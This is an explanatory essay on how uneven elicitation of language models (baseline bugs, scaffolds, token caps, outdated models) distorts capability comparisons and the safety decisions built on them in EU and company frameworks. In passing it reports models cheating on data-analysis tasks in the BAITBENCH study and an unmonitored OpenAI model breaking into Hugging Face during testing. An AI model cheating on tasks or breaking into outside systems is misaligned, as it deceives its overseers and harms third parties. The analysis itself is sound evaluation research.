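A paper can also exaggerate its gains by measuring the starting model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the score given for the starting model was well below the official one or the one from Hochlehnert's tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly measured starting model. (Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert study, so the two aren't fully independent.)

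Likely causes included the wrong prompt format, unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and software that failed to recognise correct answers. If training mainly helps a model cope with a badly designed test, a better prompt could do the same without training.

In the best-known example, *Spurious Rewards* claimed that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. The paper put the model's score before training at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. Using the higher starting score, the gains fall to about 6 points for random rewards and about 13 for correct rewards.

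These smaller figures combine one group's score for the starting model with another group's scores for the trained ones, which is also an unequal comparison. Better test conditions might have raised the trained models' scores too. The real gain from random rewards would be between 6 points, if better conditions didn't help the trained models at all, and 21 points, if they helped them as much as they helped the starting model. Narrowing this range requires testing the models from before and after training under the same good conditions. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers so that others can do this.

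The starting model's abilities also matter. *Spurious Rewards* itself reported that the trick often failed on models from other families. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this and similar surprising claims, including the claim that one training example can work as well as a whole dataset. They attribute the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task.

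### Plain recipes against newer methods

Developers usually train reasoning models in two stages. They first train the model on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning. Several recent methods mix the two stages and reportedly produce better results. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the claimed advantage to faulty baselines.

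A bug in a popular software library caused most of the shortfall in the supervised baseline's score. To save memory, the library splits each batch of examples into pieces, and it should add up the adjustments calculated from all of them. With one memory-saving option switched on, it used only the first piece. A second bug gave examples the wrong weights. Fixing both raised the baseline's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 the researchers got with separate software. The first bug didn't affect the new methods, because their inventors had trained them with different software, though early versions of that software contained the second bug.

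A bug that affects only one side of a comparison biases it in the same way as unequal tuning. The baseline for one of the methods, SRFT, also had a tuning problem. Its learning rate was a tenth of the other baselines', and its batches were twice as large. When this baseline used the same settings as the others, SRFT's lead over supervised training fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With correct software, the two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, and SRFT, the best of five mixed methods, averaged 53.2. SRFT still scored higher on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. When training started from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage recipe beat the best mixed method by 22.2 points in mathematics.

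Some of these leads may be overstated. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods, once each with the methods' original settings, and took the other scores from papers. Their rerun of one method, LUFFY, averaged 46.3, below its published 50.1. The original settings may also have been a poor fit for Llama. Even with the published scores, though, the two-stage recipe still wins in mathematics on the first model. A mixed method might also improve results when applied after proper supervised training, but nobody had reported trying this.

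*JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain recipe with others that had several training stages and changing settings. The plain recipe used GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. Its settings stayed fixed during training and were the same for two starting models. On nine mathematics benchmarks, the first model averaged 54.9%, compared with 53.1% for a nine-stage rival that used twice as much computing. The second averaged 64.3%, compared with 63.8% for its rival. Leads this small could be noise, but the plain recipe was at least competitive without separate tuning for each model.

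Noise is a bigger problem in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which compares variants of DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The best variant beat plain DPO by 4.1 points on school mathematics problems, with a p-value of 0.013 over five seeds. The lead wasn't significant, because correcting for the number of comparisons lowered the threshold to 0.0026. Five runs could easily miss a real difference of that size, though, so the two methods may still differ. For 12 of the 20 variants, changing the seed also had no effect on the final training loss, so the researchers could learn little from those repeats about random variation in training.

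*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler baseline that generates many answers and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. The researchers deliberately favoured the baseline, tuning it over 27 runs but running GRPO with a single recipe from an earlier paper. Under Dodge and colleagues' rule for unequal budgets, a win for GRPO would still be valid, but a loss would be hard to interpret.

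### Large-scale training does work

Reinforcement learning can still improve language models. The doubtful claims are mostly that one published method beats another, or that short, cheap training runs produce gains. Limozin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with the advance that let OpenAI's o1 models solve competition problems, and in their own tests it raised the score of a properly trained supervised model by 4.8 points on Qwen and 9.8 on Llama.

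The JustRL results are good evidence because other researchers had measured the same starting model. JustRL reports that this model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024, close to Hochlehnert's 28.7%, so the baseline wasn't understated. After reinforcement learning, it scored 52.6%. The gain of almost 23 points is nearly three times the largest in Hochlehnert's table for that model. By its own estimate, JustRL also used about 60 times as many training tokens as DeepScaleR, the most successful model in that table. The modest gains from early 2025 may therefore reflect small training budgets more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

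Gains also appear outside mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models in six areas, including logic puzzles and reading tables. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rare in ordinary training text, the trained models solved problems that the starting models missed even with many attempts. This suggests that training can do more than make a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally. On some other tasks, however, the starting models did as well as the trained ones when allowed many attempts per problem.

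## Does the same bias arise when finished models are tested?

The same bias arises when finished models are tested, although its size varies widely. The prompt, scaffold, reasoning setting and token budget take the place of hyperparameters, and even a set-up that two models share may suit one of them better.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a tester asks a model to fix a bug in a program, as in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that uses real repairs to open-source software. The model can only read and write text, so the scaffold does everything else. At almost every step, the tester or the scaffold's designer chose among several reasonable options.

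1. The scaffold builds the first prompt from the bug report, some general instructions and a list of tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a prompt that tells the model not to change the project's tests. Without this instruction, a model might fix the bug correctly but rename a method along the way, and the grading tests would then fail.
2. The tester sets how much the model may reason before it acts. The leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, gives reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. On SWE-rebench, a coding leaderboard, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved nearly twice as many tasks at high reasoning effort as at its standard setting.
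3. The model asks to do something, such as search the code for an error message. It may have only a command line, or it may also have a special tool for editing files. A simple scaffold such as ReAct carries out the request, shows the model the result and waits for the next one. Triframe, a more complex scaffold, has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. It carries out only the top-rated action.
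4. A command fails or a service doesn't respond. The scaffold may try again automatically, show the model the error or give up.
5. After many steps, the record of the run no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The scaffold may delete the oldest entries or condense them, and either way the model can lose something it needs later.
6. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, some models had a cost cap and at most 50 turns, while others had no cost cap and 250 turns. The top five models also used a different scaffold from the rest.
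7. A program grades the answer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that its scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

In an extreme case, the scaffold does so much that the model hardly matters. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a benchmark in which a model collects trade records from an unreliable service. The scaffold handled failed requests, fetched each page of records, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these jobs to the models and graded the answers against the correct records. Eight models scored between 0 and 0.974, where 1 is perfect. Neither change alone was enough to separate the models this way. The zeros may exaggerate the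 differences, because the models also had to write out all the records again, and the weakest ones may have failed at that for reasons unrelated to judgment.

### Large differences between scaffolds

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold.

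Other testers got results in between on the same 731 tasks. In *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, Joobandi (2026) describes how the company Augment Code tested its own product, Auggie, against two rivals, including Claude Code. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports a test with Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line.

| Scaffold | Tester | Score of Opus 4.5 (%) |
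|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent (standard) | Scale Labs | 45.9 |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8 |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2 |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4 |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8 |
| Claude Code | Self-reported | 55.4 |

The highest score is the least certain, because Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported and it is more than 5 points above Augment Code's result for the same model in the same scaffold. Augment Code wasn't neutral either, since it had a reason to take more care with Auggie than with Claude Code. Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the four middle scores are practically tied. Based on those four, the standard scaffold seems to have lowered Opus 4.5's score by about 4 to 6 points, not 9.5.

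Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. They point out that the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on the standard scaffold, about half the 9.5 points that Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code. With Augment Code's figure, the gain is 3.9 points, which is smaller than the spread between models, so this argument for their claim is weaker.

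The second example, from CORE-Bench, is harder to dismiss. In this benchmark, a model has to rerun the code from a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), compares Claude Code with CORE-Agent, the team's own scaffold.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
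|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |

Both scores for Opus 4.5 predate the test's correction, and the others seem to as well. The team later accepted the model's answers on eight tasks with grading problems and dropped a ninth task because its data was no longer online, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The post has no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so comparing 95% with 42% would mix the effects of the scaffold and the new grading. Under the original grading, the difference is 36 points, or about 16 of the 45 tasks, which is too large to be noise.

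The ranking also depends on the scaffold. Opus 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by 9 points with CORE-Agent and trails it by about 36 with Claude Code. The HAL team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

When CAIS tested two companies' models with Terminus-2, the ranking was the reverse of the one in the companies' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the companies' reports, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when CAIS ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano gained more from Codex, rising from 37.4% with Terminus-2 to 52.1%. Someone who compared nano in Codex with the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 would conclude that the small model was better.

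*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled test of three scaffolds and five models on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

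The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault ended early. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault affected some scaffolds much more than others, so the true gap probably lies between the two figures. The simplest scaffold also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, which could explain part of the difference.

### Small differences between scaffolds

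Other careful comparisons found little or no effect. In February 2026, METR tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It compared its ReAct scaffold with Claude Code for Opus 4.5, and its Triframe scaffold with Codex for GPT-5. For each, it measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

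Neither company's scaffold did significantly better. METR resampled its results many times to see how often random variation would change the winner. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens. Raising Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million per task barely changed its time horizon. Companies design these products for people who check the work as it goes along, which may explain the lack of improvement. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, even though there was no user.

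The comparison slightly favoured METR's scaffolds. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the better of its two scaffolds for each model. METR also acknowledges that small improvements to its versions of Claude Code and Codex could have helped moderately. The results make a large benefit from the companies' products unlikely for these two models, but they don't rule out a modest one.

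*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) reports a test of two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. For each model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Eight points is four tasks out of 50, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. The number of tokens used per solved task varied much more, by a factor of up to 40.

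A third study, *BAITBENCH*, measured how often models cheat on data-analysis tasks, not how capable they are. The researchers moved two models from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one called OpenCode. The cheating rate rose by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither change was significant. Because the changes were in opposite directions, the gap between the models shrank by about 9 points. That may also be noise, but it shows how two small effects can add up to a larger one in a comparison.

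### Why some scaffold changes matter more than others

Selection is part of the explanation. Many of the most striking numbers are the largest from a long list of comparisons, and people are more likely to investigate and report a surprising jump than a tie. METR reported a few comparisons whatever the result, as did Vats and Golev. But the 36-point difference on CORE-Bench is too large for selection alone to explain.

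A more important reason seems to be how poor the worse scaffold is. Claude Code, Codex and METR's own scaffolds can all run commands, see the results and continue for a long time. The three scaffolds that Vats and Golev compared were also all made for coding. The large differences mostly arise when one scaffold suits the task or the model badly. For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that in HAL's tests on a 50-task version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, and 34% with HAL's generalist scaffold.

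CAIS's and METR's results differ most clearly for GPT-5. CAIS found that it scored 25 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, while METR found no benefit from Codex over Triframe. The two groups used different tasks, but they also compared Codex with very different scaffolds. Terminus-2 offers only a command line, whereas Triframe proposes and rates several actions at every step. GPT-5 may need a scaffold that does more than Terminus-2, but not Codex in particular. Nobody has tested this by running all three scaffolds on the same tasks.

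If this is right, finished models resemble the optimizers and baselines in the retuning studies. Replacing a bad set-up with a decent one can make a large difference, but switching from a decent one to the developer's own often makes little. A tester therefore needs to check that no model has a bad scaffold, but doesn't need a perfect one for every model.

Testers can't predict how much the scaffold will matter from how capable a model is. In CAIS's tests, the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained 12 to 15 points from Codex, while the full version gained 4. In Starace's tests, the strongest Anthropic model was the most sensitive to the scaffold on the harder questions.

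### How well do scaffolds agree on the ranking?

A large scaffold effect doesn't necessarily distort a comparison. When HAL switched from SWE-Agent to its generalist scaffold, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Sonnet 4.5 also fell by 34 points, so its lead over GPT-5 stayed at 22 points. (On the log-odds scale, the lead grew from 0.91 to 1.33.) The lead also changed little in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test of how well models understand existing code. GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 7.5 points when each ran in its maker's scaffold and by 6.3 when both ran in the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

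The bias in a comparison under one scaffold comes from the part of the effect that differs between models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, developed a measure of this called inter-scaffold reliability. It estimates how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. For a benchmark with n tasks,

reliability = (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n) / (σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_MS² + σ_e²/n)

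Each σ² is a variance on the log-odds scale:

- σ_M² is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- σ_MT² comes from some models being better at particular tasks.
- σ_MS² comes from some models working better with particular scaffolds.
- σ_e² is the remaining variation, including chance.

If a scaffold improves every model equally, the improvement doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. On a benchmark with many tasks, the terms divided by n become small, and the reliability is roughly σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MS²). A value near 1 means the models rank similarly under different scaffolds, and 0.5 means the fit between model and scaffold matters as much as the differences between models that persist across scaffolds.

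Hardy and colleagues estimated the measure for nine HAL benchmarks. It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where models carry out tasks on live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. By the rough formula, the fit between model and scaffold causes more than five times as much variance as lasting differences between models on Online-Mind2Web, and about a sixth as much on CORE-Bench Hard.

CORE-Bench has the highest agreement even though Opus 4.5 gained so much there from a change of scaffold. This is possible because the measure covers the whole list of 34 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. If the models range from very weak to very strong, two scaffolds can agree on most of the ranking and still disagree about two models near the top. Hardy and colleagues warn that reliability falls when the models are close in ability, as they are in many comparisons of leading models.

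The estimates are also uncertain. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58. The estimates have some support from Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who found that the ranking of models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, changed across its four built-in scaffolds. However, Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable.

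Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. Hardy and colleagues calculated that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Current leaderboards rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold reliably, with reliabilities of at least 0.935. They are therefore much more useful to a customer choosing a product than to a government judging which model is more capable.

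Most of these studies changed the prompt, the tools and the control loop together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the prompt's wording. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave each model a suitable prompt format when they retested reasoning models. Choosing a suitable format involves much less tuning than searching for the wording that works best for each model, and rankings might change again after such a search.

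### Token budgets

A limit on tokens affects the score even when the prompt and scaffold suit every model. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on models from November 2025 and earlier. Both set far higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also used tools that helped the models keep track of long runs.

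The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For a budget of T tokens,

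success ≈ a + b · log₂ T

where b is the number of points a model gains per doubling. If models A and B have different values of a and b, the gap between them is

(a_A − a_B) + (b_A − b_B) · log₂ T

The gap between two models' scores therefore depends on the token budget unless both models gain equally from each doubling. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Suppose a new model gains 5 points per doubling and an old one gains 2. If they score 40% and 35% with 2.5 million tokens, they will score 60% and 43% after four doublings, at 40 million, and the new model's lead will have grown from 5 points to 17.

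A common cap therefore holds back the model that makes better use of a long run, usually the newer and stronger one, even though it looks fair. That model can't keep gaining more than the other from higher caps forever, because no score can exceed 100%. On a test that is too easy, a higher cap can also hide a real gap by letting both models solve everything.

AISI faced this problem in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks progress with a deliberately low cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate their time horizons. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do and that recent models benefit most from higher limits. In more realistic simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with a higher limit.

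The pattern may not hold in every field. When METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on software tasks, four times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest that success on some software tasks stops improving at high budgets. AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain in its own tests came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

An equal token cap can put one scaffold at a disadvantage even when both run the same model. In the most extreme case that Vats and Golev found, one scaffold used 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. With a difference that large, a cap that is generous for the more efficient scaffold may stop the other before it gets far.

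The cost of a single long run does little to justify a low token cap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing many models on many tasks several times can still be expensive. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at low budgets because few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that are already hopeless. A tester can look for the budget with the lowest cost per success for each model.

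### Academic papers that test old or weakly elicited models

Published research often understates current abilities simply because researchers test old or cheap models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. It measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5 at 150.

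In the median paper, the main model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Even in early 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The gap is in the same direction in every estimate, but its size is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that tests took place 180 days before publication. If the delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, it was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, so their figure may be too low for the literature as a whole.

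A paper that tests an old model may still measure that model well, so testing an old model isn't unequal tuning. Weak elicitation is a separate problem, and the audit mostly shows how hard it is to detect. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, about 6% reported whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. Readers of the rest can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or how the researchers used it.

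Both problems get worse when researchers state their conclusions about AI as a whole instead of the model they tested. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts do this. A doctor or civil servant who reads that "AI" fails at a medical task may not realise that the researchers tested a small, outdated model without tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices could add up with an example in which a coding benchmark score falls from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Six of the steps are estimates, and several also replace the model with an older one, so the example doesn't measure the effect of elicitation. They also didn't rerun any of the audited studies, and nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model, a suitable prompt and the right tools.

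## Which safety decisions depend on comparing models, and which way does the bias push them?

Companies and regulators compare models to decide how much testing a new one needs, when to add safeguards and whether to let the public download it. It is hard to measure how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, but fairly easy to check whether it scores higher than a model already in use. The new model looks safer than it is if testers fail to bring out its full capabilities, and more dangerous than it is if they fail to bring out those of the older model.

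### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". Developers have to claim this status separately for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

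The developer first needs a safe reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which probably limits the choice mostly to the developer's own models. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
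2. Its scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. Small increases don't count if they don't materially raise the risk.
3. It has no known differences, for example in its tools or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The Code also requires a wide enough safety margin to cover measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows about the reference model.

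Developers must run these benchmarks under the Code's general rules for evaluations, which require state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers should adapt the compute, scaffold, tools and prompts to the model, and fine-tune it. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model and the set-up its users will probably have.

This is a demanding standard, but the Code doesn't explicitly require equal elicitation of the two models. The state of the art also changes, so if a developer reuses year-old scores for the reference model, the new model benefits from better techniques and looks more capable by comparison. That error is on the cautious side. The dangerous error occurs when the developer has spent months learning to get the best out of the reference model and then runs the new one in a scaffold built for its predecessor.

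A small advantage can decide the outcome because the condition covers every benchmark. Suppose the new model and the reference model are equally capable, get equal elicitation and take five independent benchmarks. The new model passes by scoring no higher than the reference model on any of the five, which happens only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If extra tuning lifts the reference model by two standard errors of the difference on each benchmark, the new model passes 89% of the time. The allowance for a margin of error makes the test less strict than this, but a scaffold that suits one model better can shift a score by several points.

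If a model passes, the developer doesn't have to bring in outside experts to evaluate it before release, give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every major risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to that report. The developer must still assess the risks and explain to the EU's AI Office how the model met the conditions. But a developer that under-elicits its new model may also avoid the outside testers most likely to notice.

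*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a developer trains the three models together and shows that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has much less to do for the smaller two. Unequal tuning matters little here because it would have to hide a large difference in ability, but it matters much more when the new model is about as capable as the old one.

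The Code contains another comparative exemption. Developers must normally protect a model's parameters from theft, but not if anyone can download a more capable model. The clause does not specify benchmarks, a margin or a level of elicitation. A developer that under-elicited its own model could therefore leave it poorly protected even though it was more capable than any downloadable model.

### Comparison rules in company frameworks

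OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new kinds of risk. The framework covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

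For the models it covers, the framework calls for strong elicitation, including the best available scaffolds and versions of the model that rarely refuse. It treats the result as a lower bound on what people might achieve in practice. However, an update that looks no better than its predecessor in a quick comparison may never be tested this way.

The framework also has a rule on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and concluding that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The judgment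 that two models are similar is vulnerable, because under-eliciting OpenAI's own model would make them look more alike than they are.

These rules may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying it in September, when its *Path to Astra* rated the company's new Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

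Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Under-eliciting the new model could delay this analysis, but only until the next regular report, which must cover every publicly released model.

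A 2024 version of the policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. The six-month trigger didn't depend on a test score, so weak elicitation couldn't delay it. The current rule leaves more to the company's judgment.

Anthropic also has rules for marginal risk. If it decides that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway, it must report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve such a report.

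Anthropic also commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under-eliciting competitors' models could trigger an unnecessary delay by making those models look less capable than they are. But the rule requires clear evidence of a lead, so doubts about how well anyone tested those models make a delay less likely.

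Steady improvements in elicitation can also bias comparisons over time by hiding a real acceleration in AI progress. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled from its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Suppose true progress rises from 10 points a year to 20, while better elicitation adds 4 points a year throughout. Measured progress then rises from 14 points a year to 24, which is only 1.7 times the earlier rate. Retesting the older models with current techniques would remove this bias.

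### Which error costs more?

In each row of the table, the new model is the one whose release or safeguards the developer is deciding on.

| Decision | Effect of under-eliciting the new model | Effect of under-eliciting the reference model | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt a model under the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test | A more dangerous model escapes outside testing | A safe model gets unnecessary testing | Wrong exemption |
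| Exempt a model from the EU Code's security duties | Thieves can more easily steal a model better than any public one | The developer pays for unnecessary security | Wrong exemption |
| Release gpt-oss because it is weaker than o3 | The public gets a model that is more dangerous than OpenAI thinks | OpenAI withholds a useful model | Wrong release, because nobody can recall it |
| Release gpt-oss because it adds little to other downloadable models | The added risk looks too small | The added risk looks too large | Wrong release, for the same reason |
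| Skip a new analysis because a model isn't significantly more capable | The company misses a new danger | The company does an unnecessary analysis | Missed danger |
| Relax safeguards because a rival has released a similar model | The company adds risk while believing it adds little | The company keeps safeguards it could have relaxed | Wrongly relaxed safeguards |

Under-eliciting the new model is the more harmful error in every row. Unnecessary testing wastes money and time, and withholding a model deprives people of its benefits, but a company can correct these mistakes later. A dangerous release may do harm before anyone discovers the error, and a company can't take back parameters that people have already downloaded.

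During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said the lab hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin doesn't attribute the underestimate to weak elicitation or to a comparison with another model, but the incident shows how a low estimate can lead directly to weaker safeguards.

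Predicting which error testers will make is harder. A developer usually wants its new model to score well, but a low score is more convenient when the test is for danger. Testers also have little time with a new model before release, while users of an older one may have had months to find good prompts and tools. Even an equal token budget can understate the newer model's ability. Reusing the reference model's old scores without repeating the tests can cause the opposite error, by making that model look too weak.

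### The comparisons behind gpt-oss

gpt-oss is an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and fine-tune it. An attacker could therefore remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests or train it to be more dangerous. Before releasing it in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with two groups of models.

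OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level, to check whether gpt-oss might have reached that level. It also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. None of these models got the same malicious fine-tuning as gpt-oss. In biology, though, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so refusals didn't lower its scores.

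| Compared with | Results for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 | Behind on almost all of OpenAI's own tests and about level on outside biology tests |
| Three other open-weight models | Level or slightly ahead on most of OpenAI's biology tests and clearly ahead on one |

The extra effort went into the model OpenAI wanted to release, where it made release harder to justify. Let N be the new model and R the reference, with more effort going into N, so that e_N is greater than e_R. If more effort never lowers a model's best score, then at any effort e from e_R to e_N,

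S_N(e) ≤ S_N(e_N) < S_R(e_R) ≤ S_R(e)

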